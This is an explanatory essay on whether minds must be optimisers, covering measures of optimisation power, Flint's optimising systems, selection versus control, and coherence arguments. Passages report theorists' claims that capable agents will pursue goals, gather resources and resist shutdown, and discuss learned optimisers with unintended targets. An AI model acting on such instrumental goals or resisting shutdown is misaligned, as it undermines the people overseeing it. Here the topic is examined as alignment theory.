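# Goal-directedness as optimisation: must a mind steer the world toward a target, and can a program have no goal?

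## What does it mean to call a mind an optimiser?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which working toward some outcome explains what a system does. It matters in arguments about artificial intelligence because some theorists hold that a mind is an optimiser, meaning a process that reliably brings about states that rank high in some ordering and would rarely arise without it. If they are right, anyone who builds a sufficiently capable mind also builds something that pushes the world toward a target, and it matters greatly what that target is. Otherwise, it may be possible to build very capable software that doesn't push the world toward any target.

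A thermostat stores a temperature, compares the room with it, and switches the heating on when the room is colder. If someone opens a window in January, the heating runs for longer. The chess program Stockfish examines possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move that scores best. Whatever a human opponent tries, the game almost always ends with the human's king in checkmate. A tax calculator takes an income, applies the rates and prints a figure. If someone types the wrong income, it prints the wrong figure, and nothing in the program corrects the error.

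Most people would probably say that the chess program has a goal and the calculator doesn't, but hesitate over the thermostat. Researchers disagree about the thermostat too. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of what turns a capable system into an agent, classes it as only a "delegated system" because it holds a setpoint but does nothing more than compare the current temperature with it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that any such classification holds independently of an observer's choices. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and give four conditions for it: the system has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. Before applying any of these conditions, an observer has to make a choice, such as whether to count the boiler as part of the thermostat.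 The choice about goals is the most awkward, because under a generous definition even a rock has the goal of rolling downhill.

### Basic terms

An objective is the standard by which a process treats one outcome as better than another. Its simplest form is a preference ordering, a ranking of possible outcomes from worse to better. For a chess player, a win ranks above a draw and a draw above a loss.

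An ordering of outcomes is enough for choosing between certainties, but not between gambles. Suppose a player can accept a sure draw or launch an attack that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses. Ranking a win above a draw and a draw above a loss doesn't determine which option is better. A utility function does, because it assigns each outcome a number, so the player can compare the options by their average utility. With a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0, the attack averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is better than the draw. A player who needs only a draw to take the tournament might rank the outcomes in the same order but value a draw at 0.9, and should then accept it.

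A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a policy can be anything from a lookup table to a long search. A system can therefore have a policy without having an objective, as the tax calculator does.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to billions or more of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody writes their policies by hand. In training by gradient descent, a program runs the network on some examples and computes a number L, the loss, which measures how bad the outputs were. It then works out, for each weight w, how L would change if w changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

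w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times. Gradient descent fits the definition of an optimiser well, since only a tiny fraction of all possible weight settings give a low loss. This does not imply that the finished network is an optimiser.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a grader or a simulated environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In Sutton and Barto's textbook, the reward signal defines the goal of the problem, which some person has set. In their lecture slides, the agent itself has a goal, which is roughly "to get as much reward as it can". This is harmless as shorthand, but taken literally it assumes that a trained network takes on the goal of its training, which needs evidence.

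A language model is a network trained to predict text, and usually trained further, in part by reinforcement learning, to give useful answers. On its own, it turns a prompt into a response and stops. A language model agent puts the model in a loop. The model's output calls a tool, such as a web search or a command line, the result goes back into the prompt, and the model produces the next step. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines such an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal is harder to identify than the loop or the tools.

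### From feedback to optimisation

The best-known early attempt to give machines purposes in a scientific sense came out of the Second World War. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, tried to build an anti-aircraft device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state and an intended one. Engineers had long used that principle in steam-engine governors and thermostats. Wiener and Bigelow, with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, extended it to animals and people.

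Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation in space or time to something else. Such behaviour works through negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. They did not think that every machine is purposeful. A clock serves its designer's purpose, but its hands do not move toward a final condition. A gun may also serve a purpose, but anyone can fire one at random. In a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, the goal is intrinsic to the way the machine runs.

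Part of their case for treating machines and organisms alike was that both can fail in the same way. A light-following machine that corrects too strongly each time it overshoots will swing more and more widely and miss the light. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, makes the same widening swings and spills the water. The comparison is vivid, but it is an analogy, and the three conceded that their definition of purpose was "relatively vague".

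Feedback describes the thermostat better than it describes Stockfish, whose strength lies in looking ahead. The 1943 scheme allows for foresight (a cat runs to where the mouse will be) but treats it as a refinement of feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, later dropped the mechanism from the definition. He was already using the term "optimization process" in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), where he remarks that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence" for what he hoped to see built.

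He explained where the idea came from in a blog post, *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). For years he had contrasted human thought, which looks ahead, with natural selection, which does not. Then, for an unfinished science-fiction story, he invented a physical effect that neither thought nor evolved but still constrained which outcomes could happen. This third case made him look for what all three had in common, and he settled on "a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He thought this improved on defining intelligence as the achievement of goals, because a goal is "a mentalistic object". People who talk about an AI's goals soon imagine it realising that those goals are not what its programmers meant, but nobody would expect such a realisation from the imaginary physical effect. He was left picturing an artificial mind as a model linking possible actions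 to outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes, so that changing the function would change which outcomes the same machinery steers toward.

Another of his posts from the same month, *Optimization* (2008), quantifies the idea. A Toyota Corolla contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no arrangement of them is a car, so whatever produces a car has hit a tiny target. Yudkowsky proposes measuring an optimiser's power, in bits, by how improbable it is to hit such a target by chance. He also offers a practical test: the description is worth using when the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, could predict its victory far more easily than its moves. To predict where the balls on a billiards table will stop, by contrast, one normally has to follow every collision. He defines intelligence as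 *efficient* optimisation, meaning the power of the process relative to the resources it uses. He therefore calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though it produced butterflies, which no engineer can build.

If producing an improbable result were enough to make a program an optimiser, the tax calculator would qualify, because the correct figure is one among millions that a program could print. Yudkowsky's treatment of the Corolla suggests a reply. The car is optimised, but its designers did the optimising, and the same is true of the calculator and its programmers. But this reply would also exclude Stockfish, which owes its strength to the people who made it, and Yudkowsky wants to count a chess program as an optimiser in its own right. Something more than improbability has to separate the two programs.

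### Three senses of "goal"

People who argue about whether a program has goals often mean different things by "goal". A *represented goal* is something inside the system, such as a stored target or a scoring rule, that helps to select its actions. A *behavioural tendency* is a pattern visible from outside, in which the system reaches the same kind of result from many starting points. A *maker's purpose* is the aim of whoever built, trained or instructed the system.

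| | Represented goal | Behavioural tendency | Maker's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A stored temperature | The room returns to that temperature after a disturbance | A comfortable room |
| Stockfish | A rule for scoring positions | Wins against almost any human play | Strong chess |
| Tax calculator | None | None beyond following its rules | A correct tax bill |
| Natural selection | None | Efficient replicators spread | None |
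| Language model agent | In dispute | Works at a task over many steps, with lapses | Whatever its developer and user asked for |

A tendency alone does not prove that a system has a target written down anywhere or that it serves anyone's purpose. Natural selection, in the table, has a strong tendency but neither of the other two.

A maker's purpose also doesn't limit what a machine tends to do. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) starts from the old observation that an artefact gets its purpose from outside, and adds that nothing in the artefact confines it to that purpose. If training rewards long-range planning and the system then runs where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become a necessary step toward its task, even though no designer listed it as a goal.

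Telling a represented goal from a tendency is harder, because researchers see behaviour first. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is equally good, so a mouse intent on cheese and a mouse wandering at random may behave identically. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two more reasons to look inside a system. One that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal, and one with the wrong goal may behave well as long as that is useful to it.

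Their own experiment gives a small example of how the senses can differ. They asked an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to cross a grid to a marked square. In one version, they left a key on the grid with no door for it to open. The agent reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. This behaviour shows a slight pull toward something other than the instructed target. The pull might come from a represented goal of collecting keys, or merely from an association between keys and puzzles in the model's training text, and counting moves cannot show which.

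### Three claims to keep apart

To call a mind an optimiser is to make a claim about what it does. In the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko objected that his own mind did not work as the post described. Asked for an example of a mind that maximises no utility function, he offered a toy program that alternates between outputting A and B for ever. No ranking of A against B explains this behaviour. Another reader replied with a utility function that gives 1 to the alternating sequence and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that if utility functions may rank whole histories, every agent trivially maximises one, and the claim has no content. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not expected-utility maximisers and called them "hacks". He therefore defends the more moderate claim that minds optimise, but imperfectly and alongside other things they do.

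The claim that anything intelligent *must* be an optimiser is much stronger. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nearly makes it true by definition. It describes an intelligence as whatever does the work of predicting and steering the world, much as an engine is whatever turns other energy into motion. The companion's argument for the claim is that good prediction itself requires steering, because it takes experiments, and someone who finds halfway through building the apparatus that the magnets are too weak has to change the plan. A related argument is that hard tasks require persistence. Abel and colleagues, however, treat it as an open question whether intelligence requires agency. A machine that only worked out the best route to other people's goals would seem to be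 a counterexample.

Whether this picture fits the AI systems that companies are now building is a separate, empirical question. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, thinks that the new systems differ in kind from older software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." He compares them with a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of computers in a specified state, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. A developer fixed the operator's corrective steps in advance, whereas a language model agent, given a goal in ordinary words, composes a new course of action. This is a real difference in how the behaviour comes about, but it leaves open whether the agent holds to one target when circumstances change, as one would expect of an optimiser.

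Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. Human minds could be rough optimisers while some intelligent machines are not. Even if intelligence doesn't require goals, companies might keep building goal-driven agents because customers pay for them.

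## How can optimisation be defined and measured?

The chess program and the tax calculator both produce results that would almost never occur by chance, but only the chess program seems to steer toward anything. A definition of optimisation has to explain that difference, and a measure has to quantify it. Theorists have proposed several definitions and measures since 2008, but they still disagree about how to classify objects as simple as a bottle cap.

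### Counting the better outcomes

Yudkowsky sets out his measure in full in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering and a way of sizing up the set of possible outcomes, which for a finite set can be plain counting. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

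Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Reaching the single best one scores −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. If eight outcomes tie for best, reaching any of them scores −log₂(8/1,024) = 7 bits. An outcome in the middle of the ranking scores about 1 bit, and the worst scores 0, since every outcome is at least as good. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the targets he has in mind are far smaller than one in a trillion. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

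If some outcomes are more likely than others, the measure uses their probabilities instead of a count. The fraction then becomes the probability of getting an outcome at least this good without an optimiser.

The score therefore depends on how the outcomes are ordered and on the baseline, which is the probability each outcome would have without optimisation. Reversing the ordering makes the best of the 1,024 outcomes the worst and cuts its score from 10 bits to 0. If the best outcome would have come about half the time anyway, reaching it scores only 1 bit. Someone who chooses the ordering after the event can also give a chance outcome a high score. Each possible string of thirty coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so a person who declares afterwards that the string they got was the target can claim 30 bits. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that assuming a target make events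 easier to predict overall, even after a penalty for the complexity of describing the target.

He also connects the measure to physics. If a switch's position decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows how it is set, forcing it into the right position counts as 1 bit of optimisation. The second law of thermodynamics requires a matching bit of disorder to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. Optimisation in this sense moves disorder out of the things someone cares about and into the things they don't, so a being that cared about every particle equally would have nowhere to put the disorder.

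### What the score leaves out

The comments under Yudkowsky's post contain most of the objections that later writers developed. One reader noted that wealth and power also let people reach outcomes that chance would rarely bring. A billionaire who wants an island can buy one, and the purchase scores many bits whether or not it took any thought. Yudkowsky replied that by intelligence he did not mean raw bits in an arbitrary domain, but optimisation that is efficient and works across many domains. So the number of bits may still be a fair measure of what happened, but we can infer little about the mind responsible from a high score alone.

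Another reader imagined two landscapes of equal size in which height stands for preference. Anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach the top of a landscape with a single hill, but will probably finish on a minor hill in a landscape with many. Reaching the highest point earns the same score in both, although it is clearly harder among many hills. Yudkowsky answered that this concerns effort, which depends on who is searching, since a problem that natural selection cannot solve may be easy for a person. He argued that the reader's reasoning would also imply, absurdly in his view, that checkers requires no optimisation, because programmers had recently written a program that plays provably correct checkers and the solution now runs as mechanically as water flowing downhill.

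A third reader also rejected that conclusion, because a solution that is already available may still have taken optimisation to produce. This seems right, but it leaves open where the optimisation happened. A program that only looks up stored moves still never loses, so it gets the top score on a measure based only on outcomes. But most of the searching took place earlier, when its programmers solved the game. Yudkowsky similarly remarks in his own post that Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, while Deep Blue had to work out each game separately.

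The measure also ignores how much computation a program uses. A program that tries all 1,024 options and one that goes straight to the best both score 10 bits. One commenter complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials and mostly reflects the size of the problem. The same dispute came up in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), where a defender of the measure argued that it already includes computation implicitly, because a machine that spends all its time calculating achieves nothing. That argument holds for a slow machine facing a deadline, but if both programs finish in time, they score the same, and one has to account for computation separately, as Yudkowsky does in his definition of intelligence.

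*Measuring Optimization Power* treats a high score as strong evidence of an optimiser, because the result would be very unlikely without one. A commenter compared this to a common mistake with p-values, because the strength of the evidence also depends on how likely the result would be *with* an optimiser. If every plausible optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimiser was present, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

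### Attempts at a better measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several ways to extend the idea. It assumes a default distribution of what would happen if an agent did nothing or took some standard action. It scores an action by averaging the bits of the outcomes that might follow. An action that leads with equal probability to the best of 1,024 outcomes (10 bits) or to a middling one (1 bit) scores 5.5 bits.

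Readers of the review doubted that anyone can supply the default. One commenter noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the two places need different defaults. But whoever writes them down must already know how hard the task is in each place, which is close to what the measure was supposed to determine. The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet their scores are enormously different. Another reader worried that a machine would stop being an optimiser once somebody understood it, because its results would no longer be surprising. A defender of the measure gave a good reply, which was that the baseline describes what to expect if no optimiser were present, and learning how the machine works does not change that.

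A ranking also omits how much better one outcome is than another. Reaching the second-best of three outcomes should count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. A utility function is the natural way to add this information, but utilities have no fixed zero or unit. Doubling every utility, or adding five to each, doesn't change any of an agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the measure either.

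*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to avoid this problem by measuring utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculating what fraction of the default total comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If four equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best supplies 3 of the total of 6, so reaching it scores −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. Adding a fifth outcome worth −1,000 that never happens puts the other four 1,000 to 1,003 above the worst. The best then supplies almost exactly a quarter of the total, so reaching it scores almost 2 bits. A measure is not much use if adding an impossible outcome can change its scores.

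The review also considers a proposal by John Wentworth, another theorist, who turns a utility function u into a probability distribution in which each outcome x has probability proportional to 2 to the power u(x). A code designed for that distribution gives short descriptions to good outcomes. Its description of x has length

−log₂ P(x) = C − u(x)

where C is the same for every outcome. Each extra unit of expected utility therefore shortens the average description by exactly one bit, and maximising utility is the same as making the world cheap to describe in this code. It is an elegant result, but the bits are the old units of utility under a new name. If someone doubles the utilities, the number of bits by which one action beats another doubles as well. The review ends without a measure that passes its own tests.

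Without utilities, a bare ranking of outcomes cannot compare gambles, such as the chess player's choice between a draw and an attack. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that converting ranks to bits only reintroduces numerical values. Suppose one agent always gets the second-best of 1,024 outcomes, while another has an even chance of the best or the third-best. The first scores 9 bits and the second averages about 9.2. Comparing these scores treats bits as a utility function that nobody chose. The bits depend only on positions in the ranking, so the gamble would still score higher if the third-best outcome were a catastrophe.

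The essay also raises a difficulty about time. An agent may let things get worse for a while to make them much better later, so its score depends on when we measure it. We can't average over the whole period if we have only a ranking, because ranks are not quantities. Yudkowsky had conceded from the start that nobody will calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems. He offered the measure as an ideal to compare methods against, and it probably can't be more than that.

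### Recovering from interference

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way. The system includes both whatever does the optimising and whatever it works on, so the definition can be applied without identifying an agent.

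He imagines a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, light, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls during the night, the builders replace them in the morning, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint. Billiard balls in motion behave differently, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite that gets a push settles into a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one.

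Flint's main example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It looks for the lowest point of (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The slope of that function is 4x(x² − 2), so each pass through the program's loop changes the current estimate x as follows:

x ← x − η · 4x(x² − 2)

With a step size η of 0.1 and a first estimate of 1.0, the slope is −4, and the estimate rises by 0.4 to 1.4. There the slope is −0.224, which gives 1.422. That is slightly too high, so the next step brings it down to 1.409. The estimates keep landing on alternate sides of the true value, 1.4142…, and near it each error is about 60% as large as the one before. The interesting part comes when someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running:

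| Estimate set to | Next three estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.469, 1.376, 1.435 | Returns to √2 |
| 2.3 | −0.727, −1.155, −1.463 | Settles on −√2 |
| 3 | −5.4, 53.3, about −60,000 | Grows without limit |

Most programs would crash or print a wrong answer after such treatment. This one recovers from moderate damage because each step starts from the current estimate, but it can't recover from all damage. Flint uses a much smaller step, 0.001, with which an estimate of 3 does drift back to √2. But he describes the basin as containing every number the variable can hold, which is too broad. Even with his step size, an estimate of 25 diverges, and an estimate of exactly 0 never moves because the slope there is zero. He does say elsewhere in the essay that every basin has an edge, beyond which the system no longer heads for its target.

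Interfering with the tax calculator and Stockfish reveals a difference that measuring improbability could not. If someone changes a figure halfway through a tax calculation, the calculator carries the error through to the bill. But if someone moves one of Stockfish's pieces to a worse square, Stockfish plays on from the new position and will usually still beat a human opponent.

One of the three dimensions Flint uses to describe optimising systems is *robustness*, the range and size of the disturbances that a system can absorb. Robustness comes in degrees, and so, for Flint, does optimisation. A ball rolling into a valley recovers from a push, but a barrier on the slope stops it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the valley with the robot is more robust than the valley alone. The robot also adds weaknesses, since a single wrong bit in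 its memory may disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling.

*Duality* is how far one can separate the part that optimises from the part it works on. The robot is easy to separate from the ball. A tree is extremely robust, and may grow a new trunk after being cut down at the base, but no single part of it does the optimising. Natural selection produced the tree's ancestors but does not drive this tree's growth. The tree's DNA is not a separate optimiser either, because every cell holds a copy and the copies can do nothing without the rest of the tree.

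*Retargetability* is how easily a small change can give a system a new target without making it less robust. Reversing a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley. No change that small would make a ball rolling by itself end up somewhere else. The tree lies in between, because a different leaf shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells at once. Flint suspects that retargetability is close to what people mean by agency. A retargetable machine is useful because its owner can give it new tasks, but a small error in the wrong place can also change its target without making it less competent.

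### Bottle caps, livers and black holes

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, had earlier collected problem cases for a simple definition of optimisation, under which a system optimises for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system were missing or scrambled. A bottle cap meets this definition, because without it the water would evaporate or spill, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

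On Flint's definition, a bottle cap is not an optimising system. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a drop that gets outside has no tendency to return. One reader objected that this definition excludes too much. A very capable AI might have the sole goal of keeping a chess set exactly as it is for as long as possible, with no interest in restoring it afterwards. This AI also starts in its target set and stays there, so the definition would exclude it too. Flint could answer that the basin should include states with intruders whom the AI would have to keep out, but then whether the AI counts as an optimising system depends on which states someone chooses to include.

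Filan's other case is his liver. If it failed, he would be unable to work and his bank balance would fall, so the simple definition counts the liver as an optimiser of his income. Flint accepts that a person earning money in an economy forms an optimising system, but he declines to say which organ does the optimising, just as he would decline to say whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Filan replies that a liver plainly optimises some things, such as the stability of the body's chemistry, and that he was asking only whether it optimises his income. Flint's approach leaves that question unanswered. This is a weakness, because someone worried about an AI system inside a company will want to know what the AI is steering toward, and learning that the company as a whole is an optimising system won't help much.

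The simple definition can also exclude things that do optimise, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He borrows a kind of thought experiment from philosophical work on moral responsibility. Alice decides to kill Bob, unaware that someone would have made her do it if she had wavered. She could not have done otherwise, yet she still seems responsible. Similarly, a house might have two thermostats, one of which switches on only if the other fails. Removing the working thermostat makes no difference to the temperature, so by the simple definition it isn't optimising anything, even though it alone is controlling the temperature. Yudkowsky's measure has the same problem if the baseline includes the backup.

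Flint's definition has more difficulty with systems that seem too simple to count. A commenter, crediting the example to Ramana Kumar, asked whether a galaxy with a large black hole in the middle counts as a system that optimises for an even larger one. The black hole grows whenever matter falls in, and moving a few stars around would not reverse that growth, so the galaxy seems to qualify. A program that only sets a variable to 0, over and over, also qualifies. Its basin contains every possible value, its target is a single value, and it recovers perfectly from interference. Another reader added dummy variables that the program also resets to 0, which can make the basin arbitrarily large relative to the target. The relative size of the basin therefore depends on the choice of variables, just as Yudkowsky's measure depends on the choice of baseline.

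A solver that works in one step raises the reverse problem. To find the lowest point of (x − 3)², a program can differentiate, set 2(x − 3) equal to zero, and solve for x = 3. It never approaches the answer gradually. One reader suggested treating the computer's starting state as the first point of a path that ends with the answer in memory. This path has a basin but hardly any robustness, since changing the 3 to a 4 halfway through gives a wrong answer that nothing will correct. Flint found the case fascinating. Yudkowsky's measure gives the one-step solver the same score as a program that takes a thousand steps to reach the same point. Whether this is a strength of the measure depends on whether optimisation means getting good results or continuing to get them when conditions change.

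A later reviewer of *The ground of optimization* argues that the definition misses learning. An agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas the black hole would achieve nothing in a world with different physics. The reviewer proposes "agency = optimization + learning", and warns that without the second term the risks of optimisation would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies. Flint counts trees and rolling balls as optimising systems without calling them goal-directed agents, so he could accept much of this. His definition captures what agents share with other self-correcting systems better than it captures what distinguishes them.

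### Choosing among options and steering a process

Some of these disagreements may arise because "optimisation" covers two different activities. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), distinguishes optimisers that select from optimisers that control. His example of selection is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that builds and scores one candidate solution after another, then outputs one after many rounds. It can build any candidate, trying one does not harm later attempts, and only the final output matters. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies a single path. Every turn affects which turns remain possible, and by the time the full result is known it is too late to change anything.

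The distinction between selection and control partly explains the problem with baselines. A selection algorithm contains a list of options and a scoring rule, so anyone can compare its output with an option drawn at random. To score the missile, someone has to imagine other flights it could have taken, decide what it would have done unguided, and perhaps guess its goal. Optimisation power is therefore much more subjective for control than for selection, where it is fairly objective.

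A chess program both plays a single game in which every move counts and runs a search to choose each move. Demski remarks that the best known way to make a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. But the search can only be as good as the program's model of the world, so a system might be excellent at picking the plan its model rates highest and still do badly in reality.

Demski was responding to the original account of learned optimisers, which are trained networks that are themselves optimisers. That account counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through options using an objective explicitly represented inside it. The bottle cap fails that test, as it should, but so does a plant, which achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings without any apparent stored target. A guided missile may also fail, because it can track its target with a simple model of the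 world and steer by fixed formulas, without searching. Demski thinks that systems begin to resemble agents before they contain a search. He adds that a strong controller that doesn't search could do serious damage by pushing toward the wrong result, though not by plotting against its makers.

The boundary between selection and control is not sharp. Consider a gambler choosing among slot machines. The gambler's earlier pulls don't change how good each machine is, which resembles selection, but every pull wins or loses real money, so Demski calls this control. He considers defining selection as the case in which only the end result matters, but notes that natural selection doesn't fit, because living things have to survive at every stage. He ends unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing the same system.

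Training a neural network by gradient descent to move a robot in a simulator involves large-scale selection. The resulting network is a controller, with one robot and one path through the world. We cannot tell from its success at the task whether it also searches among options before it moves.

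## When is a goal more than a way of describing behaviour?

Chess players, thermostats and missiles all look from outside as if they were steering toward something. One way to decide whether they really are might be to ask whether their behaviour maximises some utility function. But every behaviour does, even that of the program that alternates between A and B for ever. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe that works for any system at all:

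U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

A history here is everything that has happened so far. On this recipe, the tax calculator scores 1 each time it prints the figure its rules produce. To ensure that no other program could score more, U must also give 0 for ever after the first departure from those rules. Suppose the calculator's owner switches it off after ten sums, but would leave it running for a hundred if it once printed a wrong figure. Without that condition, printing one wrong figure would lose 1 point but gain 90 from the extra sums, so the calculator would not be maximising U.

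Even with the repair, we learn nothing about the calculator from U, because we must already know the program to write U down. This is the triviality problem. If every system maximises a utility function, knowing that an AI system does so gives us no reason to expect it to acquire resources or do anything else in particular.

### A robot that shoots at blue things

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) imagines a robot that rolls forward, sweeps a camera around, and fires a laser at any part of the picture whose blue value passes a threshold. Anyone watching it would conclude that its purpose is to rid the world of blue objects. But when a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram every time. If someone fits a colour-inverting lens to the camera, the robot shoots at yellow things and doesn't resist the lens or correct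 for it. Adding a side module with human intelligence, which understands holograms perfectly, doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because the firing program doesn't use the module's knowledge.

One could amend the goal to cover these cases by saying that the robot minimises whatever looks blue through its present lens, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, where adding terms until the formula fits every known point makes it predict new points badly. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If the Department of Homeland Security built it to shoot terrorists in blue uniforms, only the department had that goal.

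A reader who favoured control theory objected that a goal can be real even if we can explain the mechanism behind it. In his view, the robot holds the number of blue objects at zero much as a thermostat holds a temperature, and the hologram is a disturbance it can't handle. Alexander answered that a real goal would survive changes of context, so a robot that wanted to kill terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to build cars. That test seems too strict. Stockfish does nothing to stop people from editing its scoring rule, but it still steers toward checkmate until they change it.

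Another reader suggested a better test: whether a system would decide differently if its decisions had different effects. The robot fails, since it fires whether or not firing removes anything blue. Stockfish passes, at least within the game, because it will sacrifice its queen if that leads to mate but keep it if the enemy king can escape.

However, the test can be hard to apply by observing behaviour alone. Wei Dai, another commenter, described a second robot that models the world as a grid of coloured cells, always predicts that a shot will change a cell's colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. It chooses actions for their predicted results, but its model is so crude that it behaves exactly like Alexander's robot, which has no represented goal.

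### The coherence argument

Some theorists have tried to show that any sufficiently capable agent must have something like a utility function, because otherwise it would keep making bad bargains. Suppose an agent prefers a red mug to a blue one, a blue mug to a green one, and a green mug to a red one, and will pay a cent to exchange any mug for one it prefers. If it starts with the red mug, a dealer can trade it the green mug for the red one and a cent, then the blue for the green and a cent, then the red for the blue and a cent. The agent ends up with its original mug and three cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

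Economists and philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy (here, keeping the mug) was better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

The mug trader's preferences run in a circle. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms:

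- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

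The coherence argument says that an agent whose preferences can't be represented by an expected utility function is liable to follow dominated strategies. Very capable agents won't follow such strategies, so they will act as if they maximised expected utility. People who use the argument often add that these agents will pursue goals, gather resources and resist attempts to shut them down.

Shah objects to that last step. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a powerful agent will look like an expected-utility maximiser, but replies that everything else will too. His recipe also fits the mug trader. If it values a history that contains exactly those three swaps, it has paid three cents for what it wanted. Katja Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that people do this all the time, and that a traveller who pays an airline and ends up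 back at home doesn't feel cheated. The axioms constrain behaviour even less in a fully predictable world, because most of them concern gambles. Without gambles, little remains except transitivity, and an observer can always rank the history an agent picks above the one it rejects.

Shah attacks only the inference from intelligence to goals, and treats the likelihood that people will build goal-directed systems as a separate matter. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his logic as "technically sound" but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace tries to supply such a connection. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence can push systems toward it without ruling any behaviour out. This claim is weaker than the original,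 but weak enough to be true, and such a push would matter even if some systems escaped it.

Another defence restricts what the utility function may be about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) describes coherence in terms of utility "over some specific stuff", such as the final state of the world. The claim then rules out some behaviour. If only the trader's final mug and remaining money count, and more money is better, no utility function fits its three swaps. But someone still has to show that a given AI system cares about final states.

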